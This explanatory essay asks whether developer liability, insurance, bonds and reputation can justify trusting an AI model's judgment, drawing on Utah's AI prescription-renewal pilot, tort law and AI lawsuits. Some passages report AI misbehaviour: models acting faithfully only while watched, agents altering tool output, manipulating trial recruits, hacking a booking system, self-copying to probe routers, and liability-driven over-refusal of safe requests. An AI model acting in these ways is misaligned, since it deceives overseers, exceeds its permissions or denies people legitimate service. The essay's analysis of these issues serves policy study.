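# Developer liability, insurance and reputation as stakes behind trust in AI judgment

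## Trusting an AI model's discretion, and what a stake adds

Discretion is the authority to use judgment in cases that no rule settles in advance. Patients give it to doctors and owners give it to builders, partly because they have seen such people decide well, and partly because a doctor or builder who decides badly could lose money, a licence or a living. What they could lose is their stake. Companies have begun to give discretion to AI models, which have no money or licence to lose. Some lawyers, economists and insurers therefore propose a *proxy stake*, which the people and firms behind the model would hold in its place. It could be the developer's legal liability, the insurance behind that liability, or the developer's reputation.

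Utah has been running a small test of this kind of trust since January 2026, when it launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and decides whether a renewal is clinically appropriate. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor. The system may not renew a controlled substance or change a dose, but it has to use its discretion to decide whether a patient's new tiredness is a reason to stop, ask more or carry on, because no rule settles that.

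There are decent reasons to let AI renew prescriptions. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that many patients cannot easily reach or afford a doctor for a renewal, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. Deciding how much to allow, and how soon, is harder. Utah's plan reduces doctors' review in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review each one afterwards, and then they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. In July, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

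A firm that lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) approve payments faces the same decision but has less time to correct a mistake. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for financial guarantees on AI agents, stresses that such an agent acts directly on real assets, so a single failure can cause an immediate loss.

### What a track record leaves open

A model's track record is the observed history of its decisions, used as evidence of how it will decide next. Doctronic's is short but good. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah officials told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the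 system generally erred towards caution.

Doctronic also cites a 99.2% match with human clinicians (Fortune, 2026). That is the share of cases in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases. Treating a sore throat is different from renewing a blood thinner that a patient has taken for two years, so the 99.2% figure is weaker evidence about renewals than it looks.

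Review can miss rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in every 1,000. The chance that the first 250 patients include no such mistake is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%. The chance of no such mistake among all 1,250 patients in the two phases of full review is still about 29%. If 100,000 people then used the service, the mistake would affect about 100 of them, and doctors who sampled 5–10% of renewals would review only five to ten of those cases.

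Patients' health also changes. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that people who come back after six months often have a different medical situation, and that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that a pharmacy dispensing record lacks the laboratory results and visit notes that a full medical record may hold, and that these gaps matter most in chronic disease. It added that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions on no better information. That is a fair defence of the pilot, but it doesn't make the AI's next thousand decisions more predictable. The AI may change as well, because Doctronic proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into its training, so the version that makes the next decision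 may not be the one that built the track record.

An AI that does well at one task tends to be given harder ones. In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne under staged physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Years of good renewals would be weak evidence about that task, because a first prescription doesn't build on an earlier doctor's decision. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello had warned that people accept one use of AI and soon find themselves with a much larger one than they had planned.

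Supervision can also distort a model's track record. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil raises the possibility that a model aware of its situation might serve users faithfully until it had an opportunity to pursue some other goal. The logs may also be wrong, so anyone who relies on a track record needs to know who kept it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Those transcripts came from a serious incident, so they don't show how often ordinary agents do this.

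### Bonds, licences and liability

Human track records have most of the same limits as an AI model's. A surgeon with a thousand successful operations will eventually face an unfamiliar case, and the patient can't check the surgeon's reasoning during the operation. People partly make up for this by arranging for the decision-maker to lose something if the decision goes wrong.

A *bond* is a sum that someone commits in advance and forfeits to the injured party if they fail to keep a promise. Contractors on government projects post bonds against failure to perform, as *Quantifying Trust* sets out, while doctors, lawyers and accountants rely on liability insurance. The difference makes sense because a poor diagnosis is often harder to recognise than a half-built bridge. A *licence* is another kind of stake, since the state can withdraw it and end the holder's right to practise.

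Liability stands behind both, mostly under *tort* law, which covers civil wrongs, other than broken contracts, for which a court can order one party to pay another. The payment is called *damages*. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish and deter. Under *negligence*, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Weil's example is a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else. Under *strict liability*, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for any harm that results, however careful they were. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products.

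A professional who fears a large judgment buys insurance, paying a *premium* for cover up to a *policy limit*. The Utah Administrative Code's *Qualifications for Licensure* requires an online contract pharmacy to show cover of at least $1 million per occurrence, with a policy limit of at least $3 million. A pharmacy with the minimum cover that caused $5 million of harm in one incident could expect $1 million from its insurer and would owe the other $4 million itself. If the pharmacy is a company, *limited liability* means its shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so the victim can pursue the company's assets but not its owners' houses.

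### Three jobs that come apart

A stake can give its holder a motive for care, signal that the holder's work is sound, and compensate victims. It works as a signal because a party that knows its own work and still puts money behind it presumably expects to keep the money, while a careless rival would find the same promise expensive. Arguments for a stake often shift between these purposes, but many stakes serve one well and another badly. The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a strong motive for care but pays an injured patient nothing. A generous insurance policy pays the patient but may weaken the doctor's motive, since the insurer bears the loss (economists call this moral hazard). A huge legal claim against a firm with few assets can fail both to motivate care and to compensate victims, because the firm cannot pay it.

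Signals of quality also become less useful over time. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to cover customers against copyright claims arising from its AI tools as a credible signal of quality, and report that within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were offering the same. (Dattani and Kvist founded a company that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, and Trout consults for it, so they have a commercial interest in the point.) But once every vendor makes the promise, a buyer can no longer use it to tell the better product from the worse one, although it still covers the buyer if a claim arises.

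Doctronic's case shows that a company can signal confidence in its AI without ensuring that injured patients would be compensated. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", and the company announced a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI. Together these sent a very clear signal. Yet in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that, under Doctronic's terms of service, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced those terms, an injured patient could have recovered almost nothing. The office proposed striking the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals.

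Doctronic's revised *Terms of Service* keeps the old cap for the free AI tool, but for Utah renewals it limits the company's total liability to whatever its insurance will cover, so far as the law permits. This is far better for patients, but it adds less to the company's motive to be careful, because the insurer pays most of the bill up to the limit and, if the clause holds up, Doctronic owes nothing above it. The company itself still risks mostly a higher premium, damage to its reputation, and the loss of an agreement that the state can end at any time.

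### Who loses when a model decides badly

The model loses nothing, since it owns no assets that a court could seize and, as the consumer group Public Citizen wrote in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), "No software application holds a medical license." Utah officials have suggested licensing medical AI somewhat as the state licenses physicians, with a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Withdrawing such a licence would cost the company its revenue, but nobody has shown that the model would lose anything it values.

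*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which agents themselves post cryptocurrency as collateral against damage they might do, though it recommends starting with liability for the human creator or operator. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that no one should find a firm run by agents credible unless it has collateral or insurance. Such collateral can compensate victims, but it gives the agent a motive to avoid harm only if the prospect of losing it affects the agent's choices. Usually, some person or company supplied the money and will bear the loss.

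Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, say explicitly that the company providing the agent makes the deposit in their prototype. The company might promise, for instance, that its email assistant will write only to listed addresses. It then locks up a reserve and sets a payout for each breach. A user who suspects a breach files a claim with a smaller deposit, which is meant to discourage frivolous claims. An independent verifier compares the logged actions with the promise, and a confirmed breach triggers the payout automatically. Across three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% once the agents kept better-structured records, with false alarms at around 7%.

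The bond works best where the agent has the least discretion, because the prototype only handles rules that a program can check, such as a ban on paying a particular account. It leaves out rules that need interpretation, such as the paper's example of a ban on sending money to people the user doesn't like.

The stakes that might support trust in a model's judgment itself are proxy stakes, which fall on firms and people rather than on the model. Liability makes a firm pay when a court finds it responsible. Insurance commits an insurer to covering that claim, which gives the insurer its own reason to examine the risk closely. Damage to a firm's reputation loses it future customers. All three influence the people who decide how to train, test and use a model, but those people may not be closely involved in the decision that goes wrong.

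In Utah, Doctronic's terms make a licensed physician the named prescriber of every renewal, whether or not that physician reviews it. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients keep their legal remedies. Utah has in effect suspended the stake most people associate with a doctor's judgment, the licence, while keeping the risk of lawsuits. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar split in a second pilot, with Legion.

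In other cases, the dispute is between the deployer, the business that uses a model, and the developer that trained it. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson said that health systems are responsible for now. In November the American Medical Association called for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*.

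Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 capped liability to customers at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer who paid $20,000 a year and lost $2 million to an agent's mistake could recover at most $20,000 unless an exception applied. But the cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so a stranger harmed by the agent can still sue in tort. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one developer's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

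## The argument from a developer's stake to trust in a model

A man in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

Suppose the person who lost the place sued and the developer had to pay. People who favour proxy stakes think the prospect of such payments gives the next user some reason to trust the agent. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

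1. When a model's bad judgment harms someone, somebody detects the harm.
2. Somebody can trace the harm to the model.
3. The developer pays for it.
4. The developer expects to pay, and so changes what it does.
5. The developer is able to improve the model's judgment.
6. So a user may trust the model's judgment more than its track record alone would justify.

The first three premises determine how much a developer should expect to pay for a mistake. Suppose a mistake does $1 million of harm. If there is a 50% chance that someone notices the harm, a 50% chance that it is then traced to the model, and the developer then pays for half of it, the expected payment is $125,000. A developer that cared only about the money would spend up to $125,000 to prevent the mistake, even though preventing it would avoid $1 million of harm.

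### From a harmful decision to a payment

Whoever lost the place in the fitness class probably found out quickly, but a patient whose blood thinner an AI wrongly renewed might bleed months later and never suspect the renewal. Medicine has a poor record of matching compensation to negligence. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, reports that nearly 4% of hospital admissions in New York in 1984 involved an injury from medical care, and that negligence caused about a quarter of those injuries. Only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence.

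Erratic payments can still motivate care. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil argued that juries needn't calculate damages precisely, as long as a developer who takes a risk expects to pay roughly what the risk is worth. Individual awards can be wrong if they aren't consistently too high or too low. If courts caught one harm in 15 but awarded 15 times the loss, a developer would expect to pay as much as it would under perfect detection. Ordinary compensatory damages have no such multiplier, so every missed harm lowers the expected payment. Harms might be easier to detect in AI than in medicine, since a model can make the same mistake with thousands of people and leave a pattern that one doctor's lapse would not, though somebody still has to collect the cases and look for the pattern.

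Tracing a harm to its source may be harder than noticing it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical phone assistant that offers to speed up its owner's slow internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the developer can point out that its tool has many lawful uses.

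A victim may not have to trace the whole chain of responsibility. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without access to the underlying data. Weil adds that in many US states a victim can collect the full sum from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to recover the others' shares. Both rules work best when the event and the victim can be identified. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that AI-generated misinformation in an election is unlikely to give rise to a claim.

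Even if a harm is traced to a developer's model, the developer may pay nothing. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. The victim would then have to prove that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The developer may also lack the money to pay damages, or keep its assets in a country where the victim cannot reach them.

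A developer that expects to pay for part of the harm its model causes still has some motive to prevent it. A negligence rule also has an advantage for users, because the developer can avoid paying by being careful, which is what users want. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But courts can reward only the kinds of care they recognise, and norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still forming.

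### What lawsuits did to doctors' judgment

Economists have studied for decades whether the threat of a lawsuit changes professional judgment, mostly by looking at doctors. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used data on elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme. It compared trends in states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for instance by capping damages, with trends in states that hadn't changed their laws. Direct limits reduced medical spending by 5–9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. Kessler estimates that the extra treatment liability had encouraged cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

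Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied active-duty members of the US armed forces, who cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their families can sue, as can retirees and anyone the military system sends to a civilian hospital. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the researchers had records on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, using the other patients to account for general differences between the two settings. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many patients from places where they couldn't sue to places where they could.

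Both methods gave the same answer. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less care and had 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients did worse on measures such as death and readmission. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, so the figures may not apply to other hospitals. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that other research, based on state reforms, has given inconsistent results.

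Still, the two studies are good evidence that a stake changes behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that it improves judgment, because doctors who faced lawsuits provided more care but their patients were not measurably better off. Nor do the studies show that doctors would be just as good with nothing to lose, since Kessler and McClellan compared more liability with less, and the military doctors whom nobody could sue still had licences and careers to protect.

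Fear of being sued encourages extra testing in particular because a lawyer can easily point to a missing test in court, but patients rarely sue over a needless one. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* cites a study in which doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients' stays averaged $19,725. The extra spending may not explain the whole difference, but a doctor who thought it did would have a selfish reason to order an extra scan.

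These doctors may have feared the lawsuit itself more than the money. Kessler notes that malpractice premiums depend only weakly on a doctor's own record, so insured doctors may bear little of the cost of the injuries they cause. But they cannot insure against the time and emotional energy that a lawsuit takes. Kessler and McClellan's later results imply that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment for elderly heart patients by about 6%. A large AI developer hands that burden to its lawyers, and it may also weigh the money less emotionally than a doctor would. The size of the effect on doctors is therefore a poor guide to its size for developers.

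The kind of effect is more likely to carry over from medicine to AI. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes positive defensive medicine (ordering extra tests or procedures) from negative defensive medicine (refusing to perform risky ones). A developer could build either habit into a model, by having it add warnings and send users to a professional when they don't need one, or by having it decline the request.

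Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests for prescription renewals, of which 100 are unsafe. It approves ten of the unsafe requests and refuses 50 of the safe ones. Its developer, worried about lawsuits, makes it more cautious, and it now approves only two unsafe requests but refuses 300 safe ones. Harmful approvals have dropped by 80%, and the developer's legal exposure has dropped by roughly as much, yet the model is no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The 300 patients whose safe requests are refused lose time and may miss doses, but few of them will sue.

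Competition limits this caution somewhat, because patients can leave a service that keeps turning them away. Caution can also be good judgment, especially when a system is new. But a low rate of harmful approvals can result from caution alone, so it is not enough to show that a stake has improved a model. Doctronic's reported lean towards caution could mean that the system identifies doubtful cases well, or only that it has a low threshold for referring patients to a doctor. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many of the referred patients could safely have had their renewal immediately.

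### The double agency problem

A developer may want better judgment as well as fewer lawsuits. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the producer of an AI agent is generally in the best position to reduce its risks because it chooses the training data and safeguards. Weil prefers liability to detailed rules mainly because liability makes the companies, which have most of the expertise, find out which precautions work, so the government doesn't need to know.

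Developers with a stake in safety may still be unable to make their models safe. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that even the leading labs don't really know how to build safe systems. He suggested that a lab that isn't confident can wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to inspect its models. Waiting prevents harm, and it makes a release slightly informative, because a company with money at stake has decided that the model is ready, but it doesn't itself improve the model's judgment. Weil also accepts that liability alone will not produce enough safety research, because a lab that pays for a discovery cannot easily stop its rivals from using it.

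Economists speak of an *agency problem* when one party acts for another but has different aims or knows things the other doesn't. Someone who relies on an AI model has a *double agency problem*, because the developer's aims may differ from the user's and the model may not do what the developer wants. A stake influences the developer's motives, but it affects the model only through what the developer then does to it.

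In the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with a serious risk of extreme side effects. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly and, rather than report this, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terribly and sue. Probably neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A court can order either company to pay damages, but that prevents a repeat only if someone works out why the system behaved that way and trains the tendency out of it.

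How much this matters depends on why models fail. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, agrees that incentives designed for humans may not work on AI, and quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". But Kolt also argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motive. If a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar case, its developer needs to test it on more such cases, not deter it, and a developer with money at stake has a reason to do that testing. For mistakes of this kind, the argument from the developer's stake holds up fairly well.

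The argument is weak when a model has picked up an aim that nobody gave it. Arbel and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that learned to trade shares began driving up prices in order to sell, though no human had asked them to. A developer's fear of paying damages has no direct influence on such an agent.

Employers have long been in a similar position. The law makes them pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, which gives them a reason to hire and supervise carefully. But employees also have a stake, because they can lose their jobs and victims can sue them too. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the general point that agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, encourages loyalty by exposing the agent to penalties.

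Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could hold only Walmart liable. Walmart could screen its staff better, but it can't watch every employee all day. The employee knows about the attack in advance and can easily prevent it, so a law that couldn't reach the employee would lose its most direct way of stopping the killings. The law is in roughly that position with AI models today, because it can hold the developer liable but not the model.

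A developer can shut a model down or retrain it. Retraining goes further than anything an employer can do to an employee, because it changes what the model is disposed to do. But these powers add little as threats. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a developer would want to replace a model that had the wrong aims anyway. A capable model with such aims would already expect to be shut down if anyone discovered them, so the threat of further punishment would hardly change its incentives.

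A developer is perhaps better compared to a dog owner than to an employer. The victim of a dog bite sues the owner. The lawsuit doesn't deter the dog, but the rule still works because owners can use a lead and soon learn what their dogs are like. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how training goes wrong with a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and learns that the bedroom is allowed. The puppy's owner will at least find the wet carpet, but a developer might not discover a similar gap in a model's training until a user runs into it. The gap could stay hidden for much longer if the model behaved well only while someone was testing it.

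### Two models and one bond

Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, renew prescriptions. Each has made 10,000 decisions without a serious mistake, and their track records are otherwise identical. Alder's developer has posted a $50 million bond, which it forfeits if the model causes a serious injury in the next year. Birch's developer has posted nothing. A patient could prefer Alder for two quite different reasons.

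A stake can give a developer an incentive to make its model safer. Suppose that extra testing would cost either developer $2 million and cut the chance of a serious injury from 20% to 10%. Alder's developer would save $5 million on average, so the testing would be worth paying for. If Birch's developer has nothing else to lose, the testing would only leave it $2 million poorer.

The patient's other reason to trust Alder is that the bond signals what its developer knows from sources outside the track record, such as internal tests. Suppose a sound model has a 1% chance of causing a serious injury during the year, and a shaky one has a 20% chance. A $50 million bond then costs the developer of a sound model $500,000 on average, and the developer of a shaky model $10 million. If posting the bond brings in $3 million of extra business, only the developer of a sound model profits from it. The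 patient can therefore infer that Alder is sound, even if the bond never leads anyone to run another test.

If the bond were $5 million, a developer with a shaky model would expect to lose only $1 million and would post it too, so the patient would learn nothing from it. With these numbers, only developers with sound models would post a bond between $15 million and $300 million. If the extra business were worth $1 billion, as it could be for a leading AI company, the minimum bond would rise to $5 billion.

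A bond's incentive and its signal can exist separately. If the state made every developer post $50 million, the bond would not be evidence of a particular model's quality, but it would still make testing worthwhile. If a developer decided whether to post a bond only after finishing a model it could no longer change, the decision would be informative but too late to improve the model. A missing bond is harder to interpret than a posted one, because Birch's developer may have an excellent model and no spare $50 million.

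This argument assumes that developers know whether their models are sound. A developer that wrongly believes its shaky model is sound expects the bond to cost $500,000 and posts it in good faith. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have sound models and 50 have shaky ones, and that ten of those with shaky models are overconfident. Sixty developers then post bonds, of whom 50, or 83%, have sound models. If 40 are overconfident, 90 post bonds and the share with sound models falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% chance the patient would have by picking a developer at random.

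Overconfidence also undermines the incentive to test. A developer that puts the chance of an injury at 1% thinks that extra testing could save it $500,000 at most, so it won't spend the $2 million that the testing costs. Its false belief makes it willing to post the bond but unwilling to do the testing that the bond was supposed to encourage.

The double agency problem makes such mistakes more likely, because a developer can misread its own model. Losing a bond or two ought to correct a developer's overconfidence, but when harms are rare, the loss may come years after users have started to rely on the model. A patient can still reasonably prefer Alder to Birch. Once the bond is large enough, the strength of that preference should depend less on the bond's size than on how well developers understand their models.

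### Letting the model own something

Alder's bond leaves Alder itself with nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein would change that by giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. Their main worry is violent conflict between humans and AIs. They argue that an AI without rights gains nothing by following rules and so loses nothing by breaking them. If it had property, a court could take some away. Regulators could also bar it from certain kinds of business, much as they bar a dishonest lawyer from practising, and could fit the penalty to the offence.

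Salib and Goldstein support this with a simple game. If one side attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 units of value, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Peaceful trade brings each side 3 units a round, so after 1,667 rounds it has earned more than a successful attack would have. This calculation values distant rounds as much as the present one, and they say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. This is true only for a very patient AI. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. A model also has little future trade to lose if its developer will probably replace it next year.

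A model can run as thousands of copies, so it is also unclear which AI should lose the money. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, which humans would own, AIs would run, and which would hold money and computing power in its own name. Each of its legally valid actions would need a secure digital certificate, so that anyone harmed could trace the action to the corporation and its owners. Almost any goal requires resources, so the AIs in charge would have reason to avoid paying damages and to keep authority away from other AIs with different goals. A-corps that managed this badly would tend to run out of money and disappear.

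An AI's own stake could influence decisions that no human can foresee, which a developer's stake cannot do. It would not help with a model that makes mistakes through incompetence or doesn't plan ahead. Kolt also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI which cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. A prescribing model with its own bank account, for example, would have a reason to practice defensive medicine by turning away any patient who looked likely to sue. Wealth would also give an AI more power to do harm. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and suggest forbidding AIs to spend money on weapons, political influence or unsupervised self-improvement.

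Mukherjee and Chang explain that the law currently treats an AI as property, so nobody can sue it. They don't favour legal personhood for AI, but they describe a Roman precedent for a fund held by someone without legal standing. An enslaved person could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for any transaction he had directly ordered, but if a transaction merely related to managing the fund, he owed no more than the fund was worth. If a modern version let victims recover only from the AI's own fund, the developer would have less at stake than it does now. Arbel and colleagues would avoid this by leaving an A-corp's human owners open to liability for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

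## When the law makes a developer pay for a model's judgment

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the advice was dangerous and inaccurate and often came with spiritual guidance. He also alleges that it led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

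If he is right, ChatGPT made a bad judgment call. No rule settles which worried people should go to hospital tonight and which can wait a week, and doctors get this wrong too. Someone in his position could argue that OpenAI should pay because it was negligent, because ChatGPT is a defective product, or because building such systems is so dangerous that the company should be liable however careful it was.

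### Finding the developer's mistake

A court first decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care, and then whether it was careless. Proving the duty may be the easiest part for an injured user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company argued that it had no special relationship with him that would create a duty. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida agreed that the company had never had him in its custody, as a hospital has a patient. But the court let the claim go ahead because the company, by releasing the app to the public, had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. The same reasoning could easily cover a chatbot that gives medical advice.

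It is much harder to show that the developer breached its duty. If a human doctor had told the pastor to wait, the court could have asked other doctors whether a competent colleague would have sent him to hospital. ChatGPT cannot be negligent in law, so the court has to examine what OpenAI did, mostly months before the conversation. A company can train and test a model with reasonable care and still release one that gives a terrible answer to one person. Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard training and testing, but someone still gets round the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

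Claimants do better when they can point to a broken rule. Garcia also argued that Character.AI had violated a Florida statute that protects children under 16 from sexual conduct online, and the court let that claim proceed. The violation itself counts as negligence in such a claim, so nobody has to decide what a reasonable chatbot company would have done. A claimant who objects to how a model used its discretion will rarely have such a statute to rely on.

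The claimant must also prove causation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Whether or not a jury accepts this defence, OpenAI could raise a similar one in many cases about advice, because the harm depends on what a person does after reading the model's answer.

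Causation also depends on which precaution the developer failed to take. If the pastor proved that OpenAI should have run another round of tests of the model's medical advice, he would still have to show that those tests would have changed the answer he received. More testing might have improved the model's advice on average without changing that answer. Asking the model his questions again wouldn't settle this, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

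### Is a bad answer a defective product?

Product liability appears to avoid some of these problems, because the court examines the product more than its maker's conduct. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains that a claimant can allege a manufacturing defect, a defective design, or a failure to warn users of the risks. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A model's bad answer is seldom a defect of this kind, because every user normally gets the same model.

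Character.AI argued that its app was a service, to which product liability doesn't apply. The court rejected this in part, holding that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She had complained, for instance, that the app did not confirm users' ages and that its designers had given the characters human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as applying to AI the reasoning that courts had already used for social media. The court also said it was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

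The ruling offers limited help to claimants who object to a model's judgment. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, but the pastor's complaint is about what ChatGPT told him, which looks a lot like an idea or expression. He would do better to challenge the choices behind the answer, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI trained the model to agree with its users too readily. The court also assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether the case could continue. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would attract more lawsuits. It suggested that such early wins might prove to be false hope, or that lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

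Once a court accepts that a model is a product, it needs a test for whether the design is defective. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This test helps claimants harmed by a model that usually performs well, because a customer can reasonably expect a product not to encourage suicide, however well it handles other conversations. What an ordinary customer expects of a chatbot's medical judgment is less clear. A developer that advertises its model as reliable presumably raises that expectation, so it may have more to lose if the model's judgment is poor.

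Many courts instead weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that an influential restatement of American law moved design defects to this "risk-utility" approach in 1998. He says the approach works more like negligence than strict liability. The claimant usually has to show that the maker could have chosen a better design.

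In a hypothetical year, a million people tell a chatbot that they are slightly short of breath, and it tells 900,000 of them to wait. Fifty of those have a blood clot and suffer serious harm costing $2 million each. A more cautious model would have caught 40 of the 50, but would also have sent another 200,000 people to hospital at $1,000 a visit. Those visits would have cost $200 million and prevented $80 million of harm. On those figures the existing design is reasonable, so all 50 injured people would lose their lawsuits even though the chatbot was badly wrong about each of them.

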